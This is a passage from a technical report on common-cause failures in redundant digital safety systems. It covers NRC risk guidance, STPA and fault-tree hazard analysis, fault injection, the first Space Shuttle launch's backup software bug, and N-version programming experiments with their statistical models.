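Every system of high safety significance, including the reactor trip system and the system that starts emergency equipment, needs the detailed analysis. A system of the lowest significance can skip it if the system has no connection to a more important one and a simpler study shows that its failure could not harm a safety function or leave the plant in a condition that operators couldn't reasonably deal with. When systems are connected, the NRC expects the applicant to assess them all by the standard for the most important one. This should prevent a minor system from introducing an unexamined dependency into a major one.

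#### What may exclude a failure

An applicant can remove a possible common-cause failure from further analysis by showing enough diversity within the system. Each diverse part must be able to perform the safety function alone. The parts must not share power supplies, memory or communications equipment whose failure could stop the function, or maintenance tools that could damage them all.

Testing can also exclude a failure, but only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change between operating modes. A device with 20 on/off inputs has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible input states. If its behaviour depends on three successive states, there are 2⁶⁰ sequences, and testing them at a million a second would take more than 36,000 years. Only very simple devices can realistically be tested this thoroughly, and NATS's tests of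 FPRSA-R, though extensive, would have fallen far short.

Applicants may also propose another measure, such as a watchdog timer that puts equipment into a safe state if a program stops responding. The timer must not depend on the program it monitors. Unless the NRC has already approved the measure for general use, the applicant has to explain which causes of failure it addresses and how it will work. A timer might catch a program that has frozen, for example, but not one that keeps running and produces wrong answers.

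For less important systems, a qualitative case can be enough. It combines evidence about the design, the quality of development and any relevant operating experience. Applicants can't use this weaker standard for a reactor trip system.

#### Where risk information counts

If a failure remains possible, the applicant can still argue that it adds too little risk to need special treatment. Under the NRC's limits, the failure must add less than one in a million per year to the frequency of core damage and less than one in ten million per year to the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material. The applicant must also preserve adequate safety margins and defence in depth.

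The usual calculation sets the probability of the common software failure to 1. Suppose an event that needs the software occurs once in 100 years, the remaining protection fails once in 1,000 demands, and core damage follows if both fail:

Added core damage frequency = 0.01 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.00001 a year

This is ten times the limit. If the remaining protection failed only once in 20,000 demands, the result would be 0.0000005 a year, which is within the limit. As in Preckshot's method, the analyst still assumes the software has failed and checks what else works. Risk information adds the frequency of the event and the reliability of the remaining protection, but not an estimate of the software's reliability.

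### The industry's objection

US nuclear companies think this assumption is often too conservative. In the example above, software that failed in only one of every 100 such events would add a risk of one in ten million a year and pass easily. If the probability of software failure is set to 1, the same plant would need better evidence for its other safeguards or another means of protection.

When the NRC consulted on the new guidance, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, argued that setting the probability of a common software failure to 1, on top of already cautious assumptions about fires, could distort the results. It asked the NRC to accept justified best estimates instead. NRC staff replied in *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* that current experience was too limited to support such estimates. Reviewers may accept a conservative value below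 1 if the applicant gives a technical justification.

Dorman's further reason was that plants' risk models do not include details of digital components, so they cannot be used to compare how much different design techniques reduce risk. He said that staff would therefore be unable to approve a numerical case for a highly important system if the case relied on design techniques to make the software failure less likely.

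NEI also objects to relying on diverse backup systems. Its draft *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023), usually known as NEI 20-07, argues that these systems address only some sources of common-cause failure, make a plant more complicated, cost money to operate and take resources from more important work. These are reasonable points, especially when a second program shares the first one's specification. NEI adds that the US industry cut its average core damage frequency by a factor of ten between 1992 and 2020 while making greater use of risk information. That is weaker evidence for changing the software rule, because the risk models contain so little about software.

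NEI 20-07 proposes a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence, in place of the assumption that identical software will fail. The applicant first uses a hazard analysis method called STPA to look for control actions that would be unsafe in particular circumstances. An unsafe action counts as a common-cause failure if it can occur in several redundant parts and affect the risk of core damage or a large radioactive release. The applicant sets a target for reducing the risk, traces the possible causes and chooses safeguards for each in proportion to the risk.

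This process could find causes that a block diagram doesn't show, and it might lead to repairs that are cheaper than adding a second system. But it protects the plant only against causes that the analysts find. NEI's draft claims only that the process identifies the "most likely and credible" common-cause failures, not all of them. The older method doesn't need a list of causes because it starts by assuming that the failure has happened.

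The same disagreement came up in the consultation. The draft guidance had asked for independent confirmation that a hazard analysis was "correct and complete". NEI said this went beyond the reasonable assurance the law requires. The NRC replied that nobody can ensure a design is completely free from common-cause failure, so an applicant who wants less diversity has to provide more confidence in the analysis. It softened the final guidance to ask applicants to demonstrate that the analysis is "sufficiently correct and complete". The NRC has the better argument, because if an analysis replaces a backup, the plant can be left with no protection against a cause of failure the analysis omitted.

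In 2021, NRC staff had also questioned an earlier version of NEI's approach. They asked how applicants would calculate the risk from functions missing from their models, and whether applicants would assume that reactor trip and emergency cooling could fail together when one digital system performed both. NEI submitted the new draft for endorsement in July 2023. In March 2024, the NRC released NEI's request to return and replace the report (NRC, *Request to Return and Replace Nuclear Energy Institute Technical Report NEI 20-07*, 2024). Under the 2024 guidance, an applicant can propose a method that the NRC has not approved, but must justify it in the application.

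## Finding unsafe interactions when no component has failed

Some accidents happen while every program and device is doing what its designers intended. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, while operators were restarting it after maintenance. Heating set off unexpected chemical reactions that produced gas. Liquid in a connected vessel rose above its limit, so an automatic system closed the discharge line to keep liquid out of the flare, the tower where the plant burns off waste gas. The gas needed that line to escape, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices. Leveson points out in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that the protective devices all worked as designed.

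An inventory might have listed the discharge line under both functions, but it would not have shown that one protective command could defeat the other. The designers and operators also wrongly assumed that the liquid used for heating could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once supported this assumption, but nobody repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed.

Software can cause the same kind of accident by following a bad requirement exactly. Ray Torok works for EPRI, a research institute whose members include US electricity companies. He told a meeting recorded in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013) that software without faults can still cause trouble if its requirements are wrong. He also said that faulty software can be safe if other parts of the plant contain the effects of its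 faults.

### From part to effect, and from accident to cause

Two older methods work in opposite directions. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each part can fail and determines how each failure would affect the system. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with the accident and traces back through its possible causes.

When a nuclear plant loses outside power, an emergency generator starts and a load sequencer connects the cooling pumps to it one at a time, because connecting them all at once would overload the generator. In this example, the plant has two sequencers, A and B, each with its own generator and pumps. Either set of pumps provides enough cooling.

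A typical FMEA entry would be "A's output relay sticks open, A's pumps stay off, B's pumps start." The analyst writes similar entries for every relay, processor and power supply. A fault tree would start from "no cooling pump starts" and branch as in the two-server example, with a lost signal, a broken relay or a failed generator as possible causes under each sequencer.

Now suppose each sequencer tests itself for six minutes every hour. A test module feeds in a simulated start signal and checks the response, while holding the outputs off so that the test doesn't start any pumps. If a real start signal arrives during the test, the pumps stay off. No part has failed, so the FMEA has no entry for this. An analyst could add "test in progress" to the fault tree, but would have to think of it first. This example is invented, but sequencers at Turkey Point, a nuclear plant in Florida, had a defect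 of this kind.

FMEA also produces a lot of paperwork, and Dennis Bley, a member of the subcommittee that heard Torok, said he had yet to see anything especially useful in the FMEAs of highly redundant systems, because most low-level failures have only local effects. Myron Hecht, the subcommittee's consultant, replied that a dull result is reassuring because it shows that the system can detect and recover from each failure. This is a good reason to do an FMEA, but it applies only to failures of individual parts. *Hazard analysis for identifying common cause failures of digital safety systems* (Bao, Shorthill and Zhang, 2020) quotes an NRC staff review that concluded that FMEA does not address common-cause failures with a systemic cause, such as an engineering deficiency.

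### STPA in four steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed with her students at MIT, treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a program or a person, sends commands to equipment and receives feedback from it. Its commands depend on its process model, the information it has about the equipment's current state. This model may be a few stored values in a program or an operator's mental picture. If it is wrong, the controller can issue a dangerous command even if no component has failed.

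The analyst first defines the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses. For the sequencers, the loss is melted reactor fuel. One hazard is that the pumps have no power when the reactor needs cooling. Another is that too many pumps start together and overload the generator.

The second step is to draw the control structure, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The plant's protection system sends a start signal to each sequencer. The sequencer's main logic sends "connect pump" through the output circuit and receives circuit breaker positions as feedback. The test module sends "hold outputs" to the same output circuit. The diagram shows two controllers acting on one set of outputs, which would be hard to see in a parts list.

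In the third step, the analyst takes every command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "hold outputs", the results might look like this:

| What the test module does | When this is unsafe | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Does not hold the outputs | A test is running | The simulated signal starts the pumps |
| Holds the outputs | A real start signal is present | The pumps stay off when the reactor needs them |
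| Holds them too late | The simulated signal has already gone through | Some pumps start needlessly |
| Holds them too long | The test has finished | The next real signal has no effect |

This step exposes the coupling because the analyst has to consider holding the outputs while a real signal is present, even if no designer ever thought of the two together.

The fourth step is to work out what could cause each unsafe command. For example, the test module might receive no feedback about real start signals, so its process model contains only "test running" and "test finished". Or real and simulated signals might arrive through the same input, with nothing to tell them apart. The analyst also looks for correct commands that would have no effect, such as "connect pump" sent to a breaker that has lost its control power.

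The analyst should also find out what starts the tests. If one plant clock starts both tests at the top of the hour, both sequencers are blocked together 10% of the time. If the tests ran at unrelated times, they would overlap about 1% of the time on average. Staggering them would remove the overlap, but the plant would then have only one working sequencer for 20% of the time. A better repair is a new requirement that a real start signal must release the outputs immediately, whatever the test is doing. Bruce Geddes, a consultant on EPRI's team, considered improving requirements in this way to be STPA's main benefit. Changing a requirement is also cheaper before anyone has written the program.

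### Joining STPA to fault trees

Fault trees show how many unsafe commands it would take to defeat a redundant system, which STPA alone does not. Researchers at two US national laboratories have combined the two methods.

*Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) describes HAZCADS, a method that Sandia National Laboratories developed with EPRI's sponsorship. The analyst does the first three steps of STPA and separately builds an ordinary fault tree. The analyst then places each unsafe command from STPA in the tree beside the equipment failure it resembles. For example, "the controller closes the valve when the plant needs flow" would go beside "the valve sticks closed". Solving the combined tree gives cut sets of equipment failures, unsafe commands or both.

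Williams and Clark tried this on an imaginary system that supplies water to a plant's steam generators. The ordinary tree had 36 cut sets and the combined one had 256: the original 36, 120 that mixed equipment failures with unsafe commands, and 100 that contained only unsafe commands. Eight of the 18 digital components appeared in none of the 256, so an auditor could spend less time on those. The number of combinations the ordinary tree left out doesn't show how much risk they add, because HAZCADS assigns no probabilities and leaves the causes of the unsafe commands for later analysis.

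Williams and Clark's *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees* gives a clearer example of a hidden dependency, in a laboratory rig where a pump and a valve control the water in a cooling tank. The tank drains only if the pump stops and the valve is open, which the ordinary fault tree treats as two separate failures. But a single operator workstation or a single network switch can send both wrong commands, so either one could drain the tank by itself. The paper's totals are less reliable than this finding, because it gives the number of cut sets made up only of commands as 96 in one place and 120 in another, and only 96 fits its overall total of 176.

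Bao and colleagues, at Idaho National Laboratory, thought that STPA and HAZCADS gave too little guidance on systems with several levels of redundancy. Their method, RESHA, has seven steps:

1. Draw the hardware in detail, down to individual modules.
2. Build a fault tree of hardware failures that follows the levels of redundancy.
3. Draw a control structure with the same levels and identify the unsafe commands.
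4. Add those commands to the fault tree.
5. Find commands that appear in several redundant parts, and add common-cause failures for them.
6. Solve the tree and look for single events that disable the whole system.
7. Look for the faults and triggers behind those events and recommend ways to remove them.

In the sequencer example, "hold outputs while a real start signal is present" would appear under both A and B. Since both run the same test software, the analyst would add a single event in which both hold their outputs together. That event alone would be a minimal cut set.

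Bao and colleagues applied RESHA to a system that starts a reactor's emergency equipment. The system has four redundant divisions and is based on a design for the APR1400, a South Korean reactor. They identified 82 commands. With the diverse backup and the operators' manual controls in place, only one event could disable the system: a common hardware failure in the modules that pass commands to the equipment. Without those backups, there were 13 such events, four in hardware and nine in software.

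The analysts treated all units doing the same job as identical, ignoring any diversity among them. The nine software events therefore follow partly from that assumption, as they would in Preckshot's method. RESHA adds detail about which command goes wrong and at what level of redundancy, which would help an engineer decide where diversity would be worth adding.

### EPRI's trial and the blind test

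EPRI tried six methods on example plant systems: two forms of FMEA, fault trees, STPA, purpose graph analysis and HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which a team applies prompts such as "no flow" to each part of a process. Torok's team found that component-level FMEA, the form US nuclear engineers used most for digital upgrades, was weak at identifying hazards that involve no failure and at showing how equipment fits into the whole plant. The team judged purpose graph analysis furthest from practical use.

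The team concluded that no method was enough on its own and recommended combining them. For example, analysts could use a fault tree to identify the plant failures that matter, then use STPA to examine the digital controls that might cause them. This is sensible advice from experienced engineers, but the trial did not measure how well each method worked. The ratings were qualitative, team members disagreed about some of them, and the team worked through each example only far enough to demonstrate the method.

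One part of the trial was a blind test involving a system that injects cooling water into a reactor using a pump driven by a steam turbine. At one plant, the system had shut itself off two or three times when operators tried to test it. A closed steam valve was leaking, so the turbine was already turning at about 700 revolutions per minute. The operators did not know this because the control room displayed water flow but not turbine speed.

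When the operators started the system, the steam valve began to open. The controller would receive an "enable" signal once the valve was 17% open. To protect the turbine from a leaking valve, the controller cut off the steam if the turbine reached 1,000 revolutions per minute before that signal arrived. A turbine starting from rest could not reach that speed so soon, but a leak had already set this one turning. The controller therefore cut off the steam, which disabled the cooling system.

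Geddes gave a block diagram of the system to two MIT researchers, John Thomas and Blandine Antoine, without telling them about the event. Within about three days they returned a list of ways the system could misbehave. The list included the cause the plant had identified, a delay in the signal from the valve's position switch. By then the plant had fixed the problem by bypassing the switch.

The test is good evidence that STPA can find this kind of interaction from design information, because the analysts did not know the answer. But Thomas had been one of Leveson's students, so the result shows more about what specialists can do with the method than about what ordinary plant engineers can. Geddes also stopped the exercise once he saw the right cause on the list, so the result doesn't show how many of the other entries were real problems. An auditor would need to know that before deciding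 how much time to spend on them.

### A fertilizer plant and a Finnish cooling system

Jamal and colleagues' 2022 study of a fertilizer plant is, in Leveson's view, the most useful comparison of STPA with HAZOP. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team examined its carbon dioxide removal system and produced 436 actions. The team missed the need to close a gas supply valve when another unit shut down, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate STPA team, which did not know about the fire, analysed the system using only information from before the plant opened. It identified the causes of the fire and the necessary repairs with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

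According to Leveson, the HAZOP team had also given too little attention to common causes that defeat redundancy, which makes the comparison especially relevant to an audit of independence claims. The comparison is stronger than the coolant-injection test because both teams were experienced and their results can be compared directly. However, it covers only one system, and the account comes from Leveson, who invented STPA. Her reference appears to list Thomas as a co-author of the study. She also says that very few scientific comparisons exist, and that many published ones compare expert HAZOP teams with STPA beginners.

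A less favourable result comes from outside Leveson's group. In *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Koivisto (2025) applied the method to a backup system that adds water to the spent fuel pool at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant. He worked for the consultancy Jensen Hughes, and the power company Fortum funded the study. For the plant's existing risk model, analysts had identified 40 failure modes in 27 components using FMEA, and four operator errors in a separate analysis. Using STPA, Koivisto found equivalents for all 44.

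STPA also described the operator errors in more detail. The existing model had a single entry for operators failing to notice that they needed the system or failing to operate it. STPA produced separate scenarios, such as an operator connecting the pump to an empty tank because of a wrong instruction. In another scenario, air was trapped in the water line during a severe accident, nobody could reach the valve to release it, and the pump broke. Experts who discussed the work found the control diagram the most useful part because it combined information from many documents.

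Koivisto nevertheless concluded that the benefits for the plant's risk assessment did not justify using STPA. That seems right for this system, which has no automatic control and relies on operators to open valves and start the pump. But his conclusion is weak evidence about software, where he expected STPA to become more useful. The comparison also mainly tested whether STPA could find known failures, while an auditor wants to find dependencies nobody has noticed.

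### Objections to STPA

Critics say the results depend heavily on the analyst. Bley told EPRI's team that no method gives automatic answers, and that the same people should do the fault trees and the STPA because both require understanding the whole plant. Geddes agreed that finding the causes of unsafe commands takes more judgement than finding the commands.

One combination in the coolant-injection analysis had the turbine turning too slowly while the water flow was too high. Geddes said that this could not happen, and Thomas told him he had to allow for leaks and broken equipment. The table had at least made Geddes state his assumption, so that someone else could challenge it.

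Thomas also argued that the categories of unsafe command are complete because they come from control theory, but they are complete only for commands already in the diagram. If the analyst had drawn each sequencer as a single box, "hold outputs" would have been an internal detail with no table of its own. An auditor should therefore check the diagram against the program and the operating procedures before relying on the tables, and ask specifically about test, maintenance and startup modes.

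The amount of output is another problem. In the coolant-injection system, the command to open the turbine's steam valve depended on five variables, each with two or three states. That gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2, or 108, combinations. EPRI's team considered five ways of mishandling the command, so a full analysis of this one command covers 540 cases. Geddes estimated that fully applying every method to every example would have made EPRI's report 500 or 600 pages long.

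Thomas replied that analysts can merge most of the rows, which makes the tables manageable; one of the large tables reduced to about seven. Koivisto found that the number of scenarios depended on how readily he combined similar causes, so a long list is not evidence of a thorough analysis. He also found that STPA has no built-in way to rank scenarios, which is a serious drawback at an existing plant that cannot afford to fix everything. He suggested adding crude priority scores. HAZCADS and RESHA can also help by showing which other failures an unsafe command needs to disable the whole system. A command that can do so alone deserves attention before one that needs three other failures.

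Koivisto also objects that STPA produces no probabilities, which nuclear risk assessment depends on. He thinks probabilities are mainly useful for comparing components, so that a plant can spend a limited budget where it reduces risk most. Leveson replies that risk depends on how well the controls keep a system within safe limits. She considers failure probabilities a poor guide to software because it usually causes accidents by doing what its developers intended.

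Her argument is persuasive about software failure rates, but other numbers can still be useful. In the sequencer example, nobody needs to estimate how often the test software fails, because it always blocks a real signal during a test. An analyst needs to know how often both tests run together, and the schedule shows that this is 10% of the time. If the plant needed the pumps once in 100 years, both sequencers would be blocked when the pumps were needed about once in 1,000 years. An analyst can often make a similar estimate once STPA has identified the conditions that make a command unsafe.

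## Testing whether redundant channels fail together

Inventories, fault trees and control diagrams cover only the connections that somebody thought to include. Running the system can reveal others. To test for common-cause failure, auditors introduce a fault and check how many channels it affects.

*Application of Orthogonal Defect Classification for Software Reliability Analysis* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2022) lists the conditions that testers need to create to expose software defects, including normal operation, heavy load, error recovery, configuration changes, and startup or restart. The list is incomplete (it omits cyberattacks, for instance), but an auditor can still use it to ask whether anyone has tested both channels together under each condition.

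### Fault injection

In fault injection, testers deliberately break one part of a system and watch what else stops. In the two-server example, they would stop the time service, then restart it and make it send the wrong time. The inventory lists the service as a dependency of both servers, and the test shows how long each can run without it. If both channels stop when testers disconnect something that neither should need, the inventory is missing a dependency.

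Testers can also corrupt the programs themselves. *Reducing Uncertainty About Common-Mode Failures* (Voas, Ghosh and colleagues, 1997) describes doing this with three traffic-light controllers that students had written to the same specification. For each input, a tool recorded a program's normal output, then reran the program with internal values altered at a different statement each time. If two programs gave the same wrong output, the tool counted a potential common-mode failure.

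Programs A and B shared 156 failures, B and C shared 143, and A and C shared 631. A and B had the most similar code, so a reviewer comparing the code might have worried about the wrong pair. Many of the failures that A and C shared came from their initialisation functions, which worked in similar ways although the rest of the code was very different.

These counts show where two defects would have the same effect. They are not failure rates, because they don't show whether either program has a defect at those locations. The team had not checked the locations by hand. A traffic-light controller has few possible outputs, so two unrelated errors are more likely to match than they would be in a program that calculates an aircraft's position.

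Fault injection covers only the faults that testers choose. The easiest fault to inject is stopping a component completely, but a component that slows down or sends plausible wrong values may do more harm.

### Forced failover

In a forced failover, testers stop the primary channel while it is handling realistic traffic and check that the backup takes over. This can reveal that the backup has old data, an expired password or a network route that has not worked since installation. The test should also include the return to normal operation, because recovery can fail separately, as it did at NATS.

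The result depends on how the testers stop the primary. Cutting its power imitates only a hardware fault, and NATS's backup would probably have passed that test. Testers should also freeze the program, fill its memory and make it raise an exception, since each may affect the backup differently.

### The same bad input to every channel

Testers can send every channel messages that are cut short, contain impossible dates or arrive in the wrong order. If one message stops two channels, they share a weakness, even if the architecture documents describe them as independent. But malformed messages would not have reproduced the NATS failure, because the flight plan that triggered it was valid.

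Testers could have found that coupling by planting a defect. They could have changed a test copy of the program to raise a critical exception whenever it read a certain flight number, installed the copy on both processors, and submitted a flight plan with that number. Both processors would have stopped in turn, which would have shown that the system had no means of keeping a dangerous plan away from the second processor. The test would not have identified which real plans were dangerous.

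If an input makes every channel give the same wrong answer and keep running, the testers need the right answer from another source.

### Load and timing: the first Space Shuttle launch attempt

Load tests raise traffic to its peak and beyond to see whether channels or layers compete for the same resource. A full-scale exercise of NATS's manual fallback, for example, would probably have shown staff competing for the seven data-entry terminals. Timing defects are harder to find because the same test can pass many times before it fails.

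On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the first planned Space Shuttle launch, the astronauts could not start the backup flight software. Garman (1981), who was deputy chief of NASA's spacecraft software division, explains why in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*.

The Shuttle had five identical computers. Four ran the same primary program, written by IBM, and the fifth ran a backup program written by Rockwell. NASA added the backup in 1976 because it feared that one software defect could disable all four primary computers. The two programs had different operating systems but shared a requirements specification, a programming language and a compiler.

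The backup listened as the primary computers fetched data from sensors, so that it would be ready to take over. To protect itself from a faulty primary, it stopped listening to any data line on which a fetch came at an unexpected time. This safeguard against the primary and backup failing together made the backup depend on the primary's timing.

The defect was in the way the first primary computer set that timing when it started:

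1. The computer had to choose a start time for its regular tasks that matched the timing of the Shuttle's telemetry, the data it sent to the ground.
2. To work out the current time, the program normally looked at the next entry in its queue of scheduled tasks. This gave all four computers exactly the same value. The first computer to start was supposed to find the queue empty and use its clock instead.
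3. About two years before the flight, programmers added a shared subroutine that ran before this calculation. It contained a short delay, which put an entry in the queue. The program then took that entry as the current time, but the entry was so close to the real time that it did no harm.
4. About a year later, programmers lengthened the delay slightly to fix a different problem. On one start-up in 67, the program now mistook its chosen start time for a time in the past and postponed the task by one cycle.

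Nearly all the primary's processing then ran one cycle late. A few tasks, including the one that collected commands from Mission Control, used a different start time and ran on schedule. The backup treated these tasks' data fetches as one cycle early, so it stopped reading from two of the four groups of critical data lines.

The primary computers had been running for about 30 hours without any obvious problem. Restarting them cleared the fault, and the Shuttle flew two days later. Engineers found the full explanation about eight hours after launch.

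#### How many start-ups a test needs

If each start-up has a 1 in 67 chance of showing the defect, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* start-ups is:

P(seen) = 1 − (66/67)ⁿ

| Start-ups | Chance of seeing the defect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 50 | 53% |
| 100 | 78% |
| 200 | 95% |
| 307 | 99% |

A test therefore needs 200 start-ups for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Dividing three by the probability of the failure gives roughly the number needed. The start-ups must also vary in their timing, because a test script that always switches on the computer at the same point in the telemetry cycle could run 200 times and reveal no more than the first run did.

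The same rule shows why random testing needs far more flight plans than the planted-defect test, which needs only one. If one flight plan in 15 million stops a processor, testers would need about 45 million representative plans for a 95% chance of finding one that does. That is three times as many as NATS's system had handled in almost five years.

Repeating a test a few times is also a poor way to dismiss a failure. If a defect has a 1 in 67 chance of appearing at each start-up, there is an 86% chance that the ten start-ups after a failure will all work. Garman says that one laboratory apparently saw the Shuttle defect about four months before the flight. He says it is tempting in such cases to blame the laboratory equipment when another try doesn't reproduce the problem. The auditor should ask for the record of test failures that nobody could reproduce, especially those involving two channels.

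### Integrated tests across system boundaries

The Shuttle defect was visible in a laboratory only if testers started the primary computers from scratch, ran the backup with them and simulated the telemetry accurately. Most simulations began from a saved restart point because a full start took longer and cost more. Each program could also pass its own tests, since the primary ran normally and the backup correctly ignored fetches it did not expect.

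An integrated test runs the real systems together with the equipment that feeds them and the people who restart them. At NATS, testers would have connected the flight-plan processors to the message switch, stopped both processors with a planted defect and asked staff to restore the service. This could have exposed the problem with the message switch, and perhaps the delay in calling the manufacturer, before a real failure did.

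Such tests are expensive, so testers can't repeat them often enough to reliably catch rare timing defects. The tests may also leave out a supplier's equipment or replace it with a simulator that always responds on time. A sensible compromise is to inject faults into smaller groups of components first, then reserve the full system for testing startup, failover and recovery. Garman thought no analysis tool of the time could have found the link between the delay and the backup, although testing might have.

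The episode also shows a risk of diversity, because the backup added connections and timing requirements to an already complicated system. According to Garman, people on the project still argued about whether it made the Shuttle more reliable.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The usual form of software diversity is N-version programming, in which developers write several programs for the same job and a voter chooses the majority output. If the programs fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong on the same input. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs do fail independently.

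Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to use radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the faults that the programs shared.

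Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random test cases. They checked the results against those of a separate program that had already undergone several million tests. Researchers in two earlier experiments had assumed that an answer was correct if two versions agreed, so they could have missed errors that both versions shared.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. On average, a program failed on about seven cases in 10,000. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 127 of the million cases, but they did so on 1,255. This was about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

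Most joint failures involved more than two programs. Exactly two programs failed on 551 cases, and three or more failed on 704. On two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed.

In one pair, version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures were independent, they would be expected to fail together on 0.3 cases. Version 20 actually failed on all 323 cases that version 8 failed on, so using it as a backup would have prevented none of version 8's failures.

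#### Why the programs failed together

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically valid, but the computer's limited precision gave wrong results in borderline cases. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line.

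Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused these mistakes, because it had already been used and corrected in an earlier experiment, and the faults came from misunderstandings of geometry and computer arithmetic. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they add that some joint failures came from faults in apparently unrelated parts of the programs. Different mistakes affected calculations that happened to be needed for the same inputs.

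#### The criticism and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the student programmers had used a casual development process with too little testing, and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six versions, where the team removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and only one pair was identical.

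Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were at least as reliable as those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They considered both programs small by industrial standards. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for theirs, and included details of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. They also argued that the UCLA team should have tested whether programs failed on the same input instead of counting identical faults.

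Their strongest evidence is a separate NASA experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. A group led by Dave Eckhardt, which included Kelly, tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. The development method was close to UCLA's, yet the group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

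Joseph made the better objection that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of its programs make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson counted any case in which a majority failed. The difference matters in some systems, such as Swedish railway signals, which turned red if two programs disagreed. Two different wrong answers would stop the trains but might not endanger anyone. Knight and Leveson answer that a program that gives no usable result has still failed. They are right about an aircraft that needs continuous control, but their count understates how much diversity helps a system that can stop safely.

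Voting among diverse versions still reduced failures by a factor of 15 to 20 in the experiment. The average failure rate was about four in 100,000 for groups of three versions, compared with seven in 10,000 for a single version. But if the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 600, and a safety argument that relied on that figure would have been badly wrong. The researchers warned that the result might not extend to other applications, and most of the students had little professional experience.

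### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs can fail together, even if their programmers never communicate, if some inputs are harder than others.

Imagine a large population of programmers who could write a program to the same specification. For each input *x*, the difficulty θ(x) is the share of their programs that would fail on it. If two teams come from this population at random, each team's program fails on *x* with probability θ(x). The teams work separately, so both programs fail on that particular input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that the system will receive gives:

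P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(both versions fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over all inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies between them. Assuming independence gives only the first term, the squared mean. Because the variance is never negative, this assumption never overestimates how often channels built by randomly chosen teams fail together. It is correct only if every input is equally difficult.

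Suppose 1% of inputs defeat a version with probability 0.1 and the rest never do:

- Mean difficulty: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001
- Prediction from independence: 0.001² = 0.000001
- Actual joint failure probability: 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001
- Variance: 0.0001 − 0.000001 = 0.000099

The two versions fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts. When one version fails, the input must be one of the hard 1%, so the other version's chance of failing rises from 0.001 to 0.1. The beta factor is therefore about 0.1, meaning that about a tenth of each version's failures are shared, even though the two teams may have had nothing in common except the problem they were solving.

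Eckhardt and Lee also modelled majority voting among more versions. In one example, a single version failed on an average of two in 10,000 inputs, and the target was less than one failure in a billion. If versions failed independently, five would be enough, but under their model 17 were needed. They had no data on the distribution of difficulty and had to assume one, so 17 is only an illustration.

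When most programmers share a misunderstanding, adding versions and taking a majority vote makes the wrong answer more likely. If 60% of programs would get a particular input wrong, a randomly chosen version has a 60% chance of failing on it. The chance that the majority is wrong rises to about 65% with three versions and about 68% with five.

The formula describes the average over many possible pairs of programs, but the two programs in any given pair might fail on entirely different inputs or, like versions 8 and 20, on many of the same ones. The auditor therefore has to test the pair that the system will use.

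### When deliberate diversity helps

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams found the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended their model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method, A or B, then has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure probability becomes:

P(both versions fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

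The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. It is zero if the two difficulty functions have no linear relationship. If the functions are identical, the covariance becomes the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

Suppose each method has its own hard 1% of inputs, on which it fails with probability 0.1. The joint failure probability then depends on how far the two groups overlap:

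| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint failures per million inputs | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 times as many |
| 50% | 50 | 50 times as many |
| 10% | 10 | 10 times as many |
| 1% | 1 | the same |
| 0% | 0 | none |

In the last row, the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would, which Littlewood and Miller showed was possible in theory. Both versions have the same individual reliability in every row, so reducing the overlap from 100% to 10% cuts joint failures tenfold without making either version more reliable.

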